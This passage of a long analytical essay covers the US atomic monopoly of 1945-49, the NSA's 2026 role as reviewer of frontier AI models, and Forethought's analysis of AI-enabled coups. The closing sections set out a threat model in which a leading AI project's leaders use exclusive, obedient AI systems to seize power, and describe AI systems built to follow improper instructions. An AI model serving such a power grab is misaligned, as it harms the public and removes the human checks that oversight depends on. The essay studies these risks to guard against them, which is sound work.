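Chun, Beria, Hoover and Montesinos drew their power largely from files, informants and the authority to investigate people. The atomic bomb was a different kind of asset, and only the United States had it between the first American test in July 1945 and the first Soviet one in August 1949. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, turned down an American plan for international control and blockaded West Berlin, although some people thought that a country with a monopoly on the bomb could dictate terms to the rest of the world.

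### How many bombs there were

The size of the stockpile was a closely guarded secret at the time. In 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released official figures for the early years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The table compares the Department of Energy's 1993 count with estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*.

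| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC (end of year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The two columns probably differ mainly because they count bombs at different times of year. The department's figures for 1947 and 1948 match counts for 30 June, six months before NRDC's. In date order, the numbers rise from 13 in mid-1947 to 32 that December, 50 the following June and 110 at the end of 1948. The United States therefore had about a dozen bombs for the first two years and passed a hundred only near the end of its monopoly.

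Even these bombs were not ready to drop. In April 1947 officials told President Harry Truman that no bomb was assembled and that few people knew how to assemble one. Truman was visibly shocked, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012). In early 1948 a team of 39 people needed two days to prepare a single bomb. The only such team was in the Pacific for a test when the Berlin crisis began that spring. The United States probably could not have prepared 20 bombs in a month.

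Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the weapon. In a study of Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, Battle counts 22 of them in 1947. The command had six trained atomic crews in January 1948. A year later it had more than 120 modified bombers, but its former commander, George Kenney, had thought a successful strike would take at least 200 bombs delivered at once. Accuracy was also poor. At a test on Bikini Atoll in July 1946, a crew that had practised for months missed its target ship by nearly half a mile in perfect weather.

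### What planners expected the bombs to do

The first war plans took little account of the actual size of this arsenal. In one from early 1946, planners called for dropping 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities and predicted that this would cut aircraft production by 90 per cent. The stockpile then held at most nine bombs, but the planners did not have access to that number. All the main plans of the period assumed that the Soviet Union would attack first and overrun most of Western Europe. In one of them, planners counted 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from allied states, against 17 on the Western side.

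By early 1949 the plan, code-named Trojan, assigned 133 bombs to 70 cities, with eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. A committee of army, navy and air force officers studied its likely effects. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), assumed that every bomb would reach its target, which was optimistic given the state of the bomber force. It predicted up to 2.7 million deaths and a 30 to 40 per cent loss of Soviet industrial capacity, which the Soviet Union could restore unless further attacks followed. It concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender and would probably make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East.

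The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and still won, so the committee had reason to doubt that the bombing would end a new war. Its judgement of Soviet morale was more speculative, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, regarded it as informed opinion. The Air Force's chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, protested against the findings. The committee still expected fuel shortages to weaken the Soviet advance after the first weeks or months, and it recommended using atomic bombs early if war came. The United States would probably have won eventually, but only after losing most of the countries it was trying to protect.

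### Bertrand Russell and the case for using the monopoly

People who wanted to use the monopoly argued mainly that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb, and that a war between two atomic powers would be much worse than a war in which only one side had the bomb. Gentile, a military historian, writes that the idea of striking first became widespread in American defence circles, though leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against a strong national ideal. The mathematician John von Neumann was blunter, and reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

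The best-known advocate of using the monopoly was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War. Russell thought that only a world government with its own armed forces could prevent atomic war, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to such a government. In September 1945 he wrote to a friend that only an American war on Russia within two years, to establish a world empire, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. A month later he came close to advocating it in print. He proposed forming an American-led confederation and putting pressure on the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after being given time to consider, he wrote, war would be justified, and "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find".

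After the Soviet Union rejected international control of atomic energy in 1946, Russell urged the countries that supported such control to form an alliance and threaten war unless Moscow admitted inspectors. He accepted in a letter to an American psychiatrist that such a war might destroy Western Europe for centuries (Russell 1948, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*). "Even at such a price," he wrote, "I think war would be worth while."

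In November 1948, someone at a talk at Westminster School in London asked Russell about Britain's chances in another war. He answered that if Soviet aggression continued, the West could fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb, fight afterwards, or submit. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear. When a newspaper reported that he wanted to attack Russia, he denied it. But in a 1959 BBC interview, he said it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war. He then explained that he had meant pressuring the Soviet Union and being ready to fight if it refused.

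Scholars still disagree about what to call Russell's proposal. Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that it was a conditional threat the Soviet Union could have escaped by accepting inspection. Von Neumann's remark offered no such escape. Perkins concludes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell did publicly support a form of preventive war. Blitz's distinction is real, but it might not have mattered much in practice. Russell told Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, and he told the BBC that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Although Russell hoped to prevent war, a government that took his advice would have had to prepare for one.

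### Why the United States did not strike

The military obstacles alone were serious. In the same letter, Russell reported that professional strategists thought neither air power nor atomic bombs could yet stop the Soviet army from reaching the Straits of Dover. War would therefore have risked the Soviet occupation of Western Europe. The strategists wanted to wait a few years for Western Europe to recover and rearm, and expected that the Soviet Union would still have no bomb by then. Waiting gave the United States time to build a useful arsenal, but the first Soviet test ended the monopoly less than sixteen months after the letter.

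Truman had also chosen to spend little on the armed forces. The wartime air force of 243 groups eventually shrank to 48, and when the service chiefs said in 1948 that they needed at least $30 billion, Truman held them to about half that. An ultimatum to Moscow would have required a mobilisation that he and Congress had shown no wish to fund.

Secrecy made planning harder still. When General Curtis LeMay, in charge of air force research, asked in April 1947 how large the stockpile was, the head of the wartime bomb project, General Leslie Groves, replied, "I force myself to forget the numbers involved." The navy secretary, James Forrestal, did not know the number either. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred". He thought the question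 of disclosure was fundamental to democratic government. Secrecy may have helped hide how weak the arsenal was, but it also meant that few of the people who would have had to carry out a threat knew whether they could.

A threat also works only if the other side believes it. A column in The Spectator (1947) argued that an aggressive state might well use an atomic monopoly against everyone who resisted it, but a peaceful one would have scruples, and other countries would know it. Events in Berlin the next year fit this argument. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the last rail and water routes to the city's western sectors. Truman sent B-29s to Britain, but none could carry atomic bombs. The Western allies supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949. American bombs did not prevent the blockade, though they may have been one reason why Soviet forces didn't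 shoot down the transport planes.

The moral objection appears most clearly in NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950. It rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union as "morally corrosive" and warned that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. Those doubts would make it hard to build a stable international order after a victory. NSC-68 was written after the monopoly ended, but Gentile's account of officials who avoided speaking openly about striking first suggests that the same inhibition existed earlier.

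### Who controlled the bombs at home

Groves had run the design, production and assembly of the bombs during the war, and he kept control until the end of 1946 while politicians decided who should succeed him. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes a letter of January 1946 in which Groves said he could no longer wait for Congress and would make definite plans, even though they would partly commit whatever body came next. He acted to keep essential scientists, complete better reactors and close less efficient ones. Nothing suggests that Groves wanted power for himself, and somebody had to keep the plants running. But for more than a year after the war, one general made long-term decisions about atomic weapons because the law had not yet put anyone else in charge.

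The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, written mainly by McMahon, gave the bombs to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over in January 1947. The act also stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets with its allies, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

The Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs, Strategic Air Command had the bombers, and the president decided whether to use the weapons. An officer who wanted to seize a usable bomb would have needed accomplices in both organisations and a team that could assemble it. This division was a form of counterbalancing, although its purpose was to keep civilians in charge and there is no sign that anyone expected a coup. When the Air Force asked for custody of the weapons during the Berlin crisis, Truman refused because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

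Dividing control of the bombs between the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and the military also slowed any American response, and airmen complained for years that they knew too little about a weapon they might have to use at short notice. After the Korean War began in 1950, the commission began transferring bombs to the military, which held more than 90 per cent of them by the end of the decade. Civilian custody was easiest to maintain while the government did not expect to need the bombs quickly.

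### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly under certain conditions. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the idea came from Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led wartime research, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did the most to develop it in the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented a revised version to the United Nations (UN) on 14 June.

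Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that produced bomb material and own what they made. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to know more than any government to recognise cheating. Countries could run research reactors and make radioactive tracers only under licence.

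Ownership would make inspection easier. A country with its own uranium enrichment plant would be in clear violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for (Carnegie Endowment 2005).

Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for anyone who illegally held a bomb or bomb material, seized one of the Authority's plants, obstructed its work or ran a dangerous project without permission. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such a penalty, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the agreement. He reasoned that a country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but twelve months or less if it seized a plant the Authority had built on its territory.

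The provision for automatic punishment went much further than the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Their criticism was reasonable, because punishing the Soviet Union or the United States could easily have led to a world war under any voting rules.

The order of the steps caused as much trouble. Countries would first agree on a charter, and the Authority would begin surveying and taking control of raw materials early on. As each stage took effect, the United States would hand over more information and more control of its plants. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the whole system was working and the punishments were set. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up control of its uranium while the United States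 was still armed. Baruch answered that no country would surrender "winning weapons" in return for words alone.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order. According to a cable from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946), he proposed banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks. This would have disarmed the United States first. The Soviet Union was secretly working on its own bomb, and without strict inspection it could have continued.

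Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account from Nuremberg.media sympathetic to Moscow, reports that the main objection was that the new body would decide by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and the United States had the majority. The Soviet Union had good reason to expect to be outvoted. When the UN's atomic commission voted on the plan in December 1946, ten countries supported it and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

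The Authority would have been a security body with a legal monopoly on bomb-making, and whoever could reliably win its votes would have controlled it. An international AI body would raise the same concern. Baruch proposed to recruit staff from many countries and spread the plants and stockpiles around the world, which would have made it harder for one government to seize them all by force but would not have stopped a government that could count on a majority of the votes. A plan with fairer voting rules might also have failed. Documents in the University of Maryland's Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

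### Klaus Fuchs and the end of the monopoly

By then the Soviet Union already had much of the knowledge that the Authority was supposed to control. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in the 1930s, came to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 as part of the British team. He worked on the plutonium bomb, and in 1945 he gave a detailed description of its design to a courier for Soviet intelligence. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information from Los Alamos, so Soviet scientists could check one source against another.

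Groves had tried to limit each worker to the facts their job required, but this could not stop a spy whose job required the most important ones. He also relied on Britain's assurances about its own team. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that Groves knew as early as 1942 that the Soviet Union was trying to infiltrate the project, and concludes that his secrecy mostly kept information from American airmen.

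Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, used the stolen material to check his scientists' work, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design. The Soviet Union tested it on 29 August 1949. Fuchs confessed in Britain the following January and received a fourteen-year sentence.

Espionage saved the Soviet scientists from some dead ends, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, estimated that the scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. By that estimate, the spies shortened the monopoly by about two years.

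Those two years could have mattered a great deal, because the American arsenal was finally becoming large. The Department of Energy counted 438 bombs for 1951, although the total might have been lower if the Soviet test had not pushed the United States to build faster. According to CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, the Soviet Union had only five bombs at the end of 1950, while the United States had 369. Despite that lead, an American attack on the Soviet Union now risked an atomic reply against US allies in Europe.

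## The National Security Agency as reviewer of frontier AI, 2026

In 2026 the US government gave a central part of the work of examining frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, to an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). After the Second World War, by contrast, Congress had put the atomic bomb under a civilian commission. The NSA's director now decides which models need special treatment because of their hacking abilities. According to press reports, the agency has also persuaded three leading companies to pause some of their research.

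There is no evidence that anyone has captured the NSA. The agency is still gaining authority over AI, so the risks of its role as reviewer can only be judged from the role's design and a few months of practice.

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes, and protects the government's secret systems. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists it as part of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Private companies build and own frontier models, so the NSA can examine one only if the developer cooperates or the government compels the developer to provide access.

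### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In May the administration was debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should oversee tests of AI models. Commerce already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman from Connecticut, argued that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools. Defense One (2026) reported his remarks and that the NSA was already testing Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from full public release.

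President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but does not need their agreement.

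The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn how its own model scored, but outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treated two similar models alike. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous in some other way could fall below the threshold.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. This limited release may come well before the public one. Earlier drafts had set the access period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework also lets the government help choose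 the trusted partners, which gives officials some influence over who gets the strongest tools first.

Under the order's limiting clause, nothing in that section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot use the order itself as the legal basis for a licensing system. The clause does not stop them from blocking a model under other laws or putting informal pressure on a company. As is standard, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue under it if officials treated the voluntary review as compulsory.

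The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could instead be too weak, because major developers could decline to take part or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. Developers soon had a reason to cooperate.

### How voluntary the review has been

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government told Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the instruction came in a letter from the Commerce Department, and that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government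 did not publish the directive.

Anthropic called the directive a "misunderstanding" and warned that the same standard, applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House official who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. Ball said the order seemed to restrict all "non-Americans" from using the models. That would include citizens of allied countries and foreign staff at American companies. Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

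The June order had stopped short of creating this kind of power, which came from a different department under a different law. Nothing public shows whether the NSA's tests played any part. But a developer that had watched a competitor lose its best products for eighteen days had good reason to accept a "voluntary" review. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the directive influenced companies' compliance.

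On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that the government had told CAISI, the civilian tester, to stop publishing its test results. If the reports are correct, the public lost government findings that it could have compared with the NSA's classified ones.

The White House also became involved in deciding who could use the new models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos for cybersecurity work, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. The companies had chosen the participants themselves. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that both lists now needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disagreed.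 The June order had provided for the government to "collaborate" with developers in choosing partners. A power to approve the lists goes further, because it lets the government exclude a company.

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that he did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme.

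### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI. Trump called it the Super Intelligence Force because he wants people to call AI "super intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office among the members. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

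The Director of National Intelligence oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA. DiMolfetta (2026) observes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the new post extends Clayton's work to broad questions of domestic technology and economic policy. Gold (2026) found in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington, and that the task force was focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. That approach is quicker than passing a new law, but Congress does not get to set limits on the task force's work.

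The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members come from several departments and can argue with one another, but they have little independence from the president, so this is weak counterbalancing. South Korea's new counterintelligence bodies have a similar weakness, since they all answer to one minister.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that take too long to solve. Someone who found a shortcut could read other people's messages or forge their signatures. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government.

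The next day, VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the matter had been discussed privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

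VandeHei wrote that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. A Reuters story the next day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two anonymous sources who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. One source said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Google's work stopped in November.

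In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. The citation looks like a polite objection to the pause, although the companies did not present it as one.

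On 8 December the NSA responded that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes the agency as saying it was working with the companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services. In the quoted remarks, the agency neither confirms nor denies the request about cryptography. Both accounts could be true, because the agency could ask for a halt to one sensitive line of research without wanting to slow AI in general.

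The NSA is also considering permanent rules. According to the Reuters sources, people in the AI industry might need government security clearances to do sensitive cryptography work, and companies might have to stop commercial users from finding weaknesses in encryption. The NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

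Critics doubt that such rules would work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The Atomic Energy Act had a similar effect on British scientists in 1946. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that both large companies and independent experts argued the controls would harm national security.

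Soghoian is probably right about the long run, but even a few months' delay could be useful. New encryption standards without these weaknesses already exist, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Until organisations switch, anyone who learns of the weaknesses could exploit them. But a pause also stops defenders from finding out which other systems are weak. Whether a pause helps depends on how far behind foreign researchers are, and nobody outside the governments and companies involved is well placed to judge that.

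### The case for using an intelligence agency

The best argument for the NSA is its technical skill. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with enough expertise and staff to attack the top models in tests and to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. A civilian body would have to compete with AI companies to recruit such people, which could take years. The NSA also knows which cyberattacks are realistic, because it carries them out against foreign targets.

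Secrecy is easier to defend here than in most of Hoover's work. A published test of hacking ability could show attackers which models to steal and which methods to try, and a published flaw in encryption would be dangerous until people had replaced the affected systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted this even though his company bears some of the burden. He said on a podcast that the government should decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research.

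An agency that already has secure facilities and cleared staff can also act quickly. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to change their encryption at once, and VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. The arrangement looks to VandeHei like "smart, proactive thinking".

The warning is also some evidence against the suspicion that the NSA would keep the discoveries to itself. But the government did not describe the danger consistently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the NSA's own notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a joint statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The two statements are compatible if the NSA was thinking of adversaries who store encrypted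 messages now to read later, but the public cannot tell whether it was without the classified details.

### The case against

The NSA's skill at breaking codes also gives it a conflict of interest. A flaw in widely used encryption endangers Americans, but it could also help the agency do its job of reading foreign messages. If the NSA had a right to see every discovery first, it could use a flaw before warning anyone. Nothing suggests that it has done so with these discoveries, but the proposed rule would make it hard for outsiders to find out if it did.

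The agency reviews AI models and also wants to use them. In May its parent department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Unlike an agency that only tested models, one that also uses them might be lenient toward companies whose products it depends on, or might prefer to keep an unusually good hacking model away from everyone else.

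Classified criteria make such biases hard to detect. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". He also says that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that it is not entirely clear why officials keep this hidden. He does not name the models or say who made each decision, so these claims are hard to check. If they are accurate, the government is exercising something close to the licensing power that the June order said it did not create, and companies have no published standard to appeal to.

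Only a few officials make the important decisions. The NSA director sets the threshold, the White House reportedly approves the lists of early users, and Clayton's task force answers to the president and his chief of staff. A president could favour a political ally, or punish a company that had criticised the government, by delaying one model or leaving one name off a list. The government would cite national security, and the evidence would be secret. The order requires confidentiality and protection against misuse by insiders when the government has access to a model, but those rules are aimed at leaks and theft and would not prevent a senior official from making a decision for improper reasons.

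Changes in the agencies' leadership and staffing add to this concern. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute critical of the administration, writes that the NSA went through a "politically motivated purge of its leadership" in 2025. It also says the administration cut the staff of another agency, evidently CISA, by a third. A president may lawfully replace an intelligence chief, and doing so is not capture. But an official who has seen predecessors lose their jobs may be less willing to refuse an improper order, and a weakened CISA is less able to challenge the NSA's judgement when the director consults it.

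Collecting this much information in one place also raises the risk of theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models and cyber threats held in federal systems could become a target. A spy inside the review process, like Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, could learn about several companies' models at once.

### Which powers the agency holds

The NSA has two of the four powers that make a security body worth capturing: secrecy and technical tools. It holds a lot of information but no known files for use against politicians, and it has no authority to arrest anyone.

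| Power | What the NSA has | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to investigate and arrest | Its director decides which models are covered | It cannot arrest people, and the June order gives it no power to compel a company |
| Files on powerful people | Intercepted communications, and confidential details about companies' models | No public evidence that it uses either as leverage over politicians or executives |
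| Secrecy | A classified test and classified findings | Developers know what they have reported, and insiders have talked to the press |
| Force or technical tools | Early access to models, and its own code-breaking tools | Developers keep their models, so the NSA does not have exclusive access |

The NSA's lack of legal authority matters less when other parts of the government can supply it. Commerce showed in June that it could shut down a model within a day, and prosecutors and the FBI can investigate a company's staff. The NSA could give another department a secret finding to act on. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* explains that the bill, which the committee has approved, would deny the Director of National Intelligence any police, subpoena or law enforcement powers. This would stop Clayton's office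 from becoming a police force, but Clayton could still ask departments that already have such powers to use them.

An NSA director who wanted to misuse the review for personal ends would therefore need help from outside the agency. A president would not need such help, because the NSA, the Commerce Department and the task force already answer to the White House. The arrangement leaves capture by a president more open than the other two routes. It would resemble presidents' use of Hoover's FBI for political favours more than Chun's use of his command. An outsider could also gain influence through an official who controls access to the models, especially since a place on an early-access list may be worth a lot of money.

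AI companies are in the best position to resist because they have the models and the researchers. They could refuse a voluntary review or challenge a compulsory order in court. But each company wants government contracts and permission to release its products, and one that refused alone could fall behind competitors that cooperated. Congress can demand the classified criteria and write limits into law, as it did for the FBI after the Church Committee, but it first has to know what the agencies are asking for. Anthropic had reportedly held back its cryptography research for more than a month before the press revealed the NSA's request.

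## A single AI project whose leaders alone hold the strongest systems

The NSA reviews models that several private companies build and own. A few people would have much more power if one organisation had the strongest AI systems and only its leaders could use them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI.

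Davidson and his co-authors consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. AI was far less capable than that when they wrote in April 2025. They think heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to use such systems for a coup, and that this could happen even in an established democracy. Their main worry about a single project is exclusive access, where only one person or small group can use a capability.

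### How competition between projects could end

By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Forethought expected the number of companies at the frontier to shrink, partly because the cost of developing a leading model was increasing about 2.5-fold a year, or almost sixteenfold in three years. A developer also has to spend most of the money before it has any customers, while each extra customer costs little, and industries with such costs tend towards monopoly.

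The computing power needed to reach any given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, so poorer companies could often match a leading model one or two years later. Whether that keeps them competitive depends on how much advantage a lead of a year or two gives.

A lead over competitors could matter a great deal once AI systems can do AI research themselves, because the company with the best systems would also improve them fastest. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. In that case, a company four months behind would be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. Slower progress is more likely on this estimate, and would give competitors more time to catch up. A leading company could also protect its position by buying more chips, lobbying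 for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging their work.

Finally, a government could end the competition deliberately. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress called for an AI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. This would create a centralised AI project, meaning a single organisation, usually under government authority, that develops a country's or alliance's most advanced AI. A government might want one to keep powerful models away from terrorists and rival states, or to pool scarce computing power. Forethought thinks such a project could stay ahead for many years.

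There is also evidence that the field was becoming less concentrated. A dataset of the models that cost the most to train includes four groups from 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty after that. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier in early 2025 with relatively little computing power. Thieves might also spread the best models, and growing profits might attract new companies. Davidson and his co-authors consider these reasons weaker than the reasons to expect more concentration, but cost alone seems unlikely to leave only one developer. If the market brings in more than twice what it costs to train a leading model, a second company can afford to compete. A single project probably requires either a runaway lead or a government decision.

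### Who inside the project could use the systems

In 2025 many people could still use the best models. Employees of AI companies worked with versions that had few safety restrictions, and the public received more restricted versions some months later. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. A three-month delay makes little difference when AI progress is slow. If progress speeds up as much as Davidson thinks possible, the same delay could leave the public years behind, measured at the earlier pace.

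A responsible company would not give the public a system that can design new weapons, and it might also keep the system from most of its own staff. But its leaders might not apply the same limits to themselves. They could say they needed full access for security reasons or to get more work done. Senior officials in a government project could do the same.

Automation would narrow access further. A company whose researchers need the strongest model for their daily work has to let hundreds of them use it. Once copies of the model do most of the research, far fewer people need it for their work, and managers can cut off everyone else's access without slowing the research.

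Forethought illustrates exclusive access with a fictional Project Prometheus. For a project like this to give its leaders a path to power, several things have to be true:

- The project is far ahead of everyone else, and stays ahead long enough for its leaders to act.
- It keeps its most powerful systems from the public and most of its staff, but not from its leaders.
- The systems follow the leaders' instructions, even when the purpose is improper.
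- The systems are good enough at strategy, hacking or weapons development to overcome the institutions that would resist.
- At least one of the leaders wants to seize power.

None of these conditions is far-fetched, but all of them have to hold at once. They are also connected: a large lead, for instance, makes it easier to keep a system secret, because no competitor is about to release a similar one. Treating the conditions as independent and multiplying their probabilities would therefore understate the danger. Davidson and his co-authors think the risk remains serious when several companies are about equally capable, although much lower than with a single project.

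### Replacing the people who could refuse

Every captor in the historical cases depended on other people, such as the classmate who brought Chun Doo-hwan a division and the bookkeeper who took Montesinos's tape. Forethought argues more generally that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this spreads power through society because any of these people can refuse an order or report it.

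AI systems that do the same work could obey one person. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which this might come about, and in each of them the people in charge have an ordinary reason for the decision:

- An AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers persuade the company that this would reduce productivity.
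- During a confrontation with a rival power, an army buys robots to replace soldiers. Its engineers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first.
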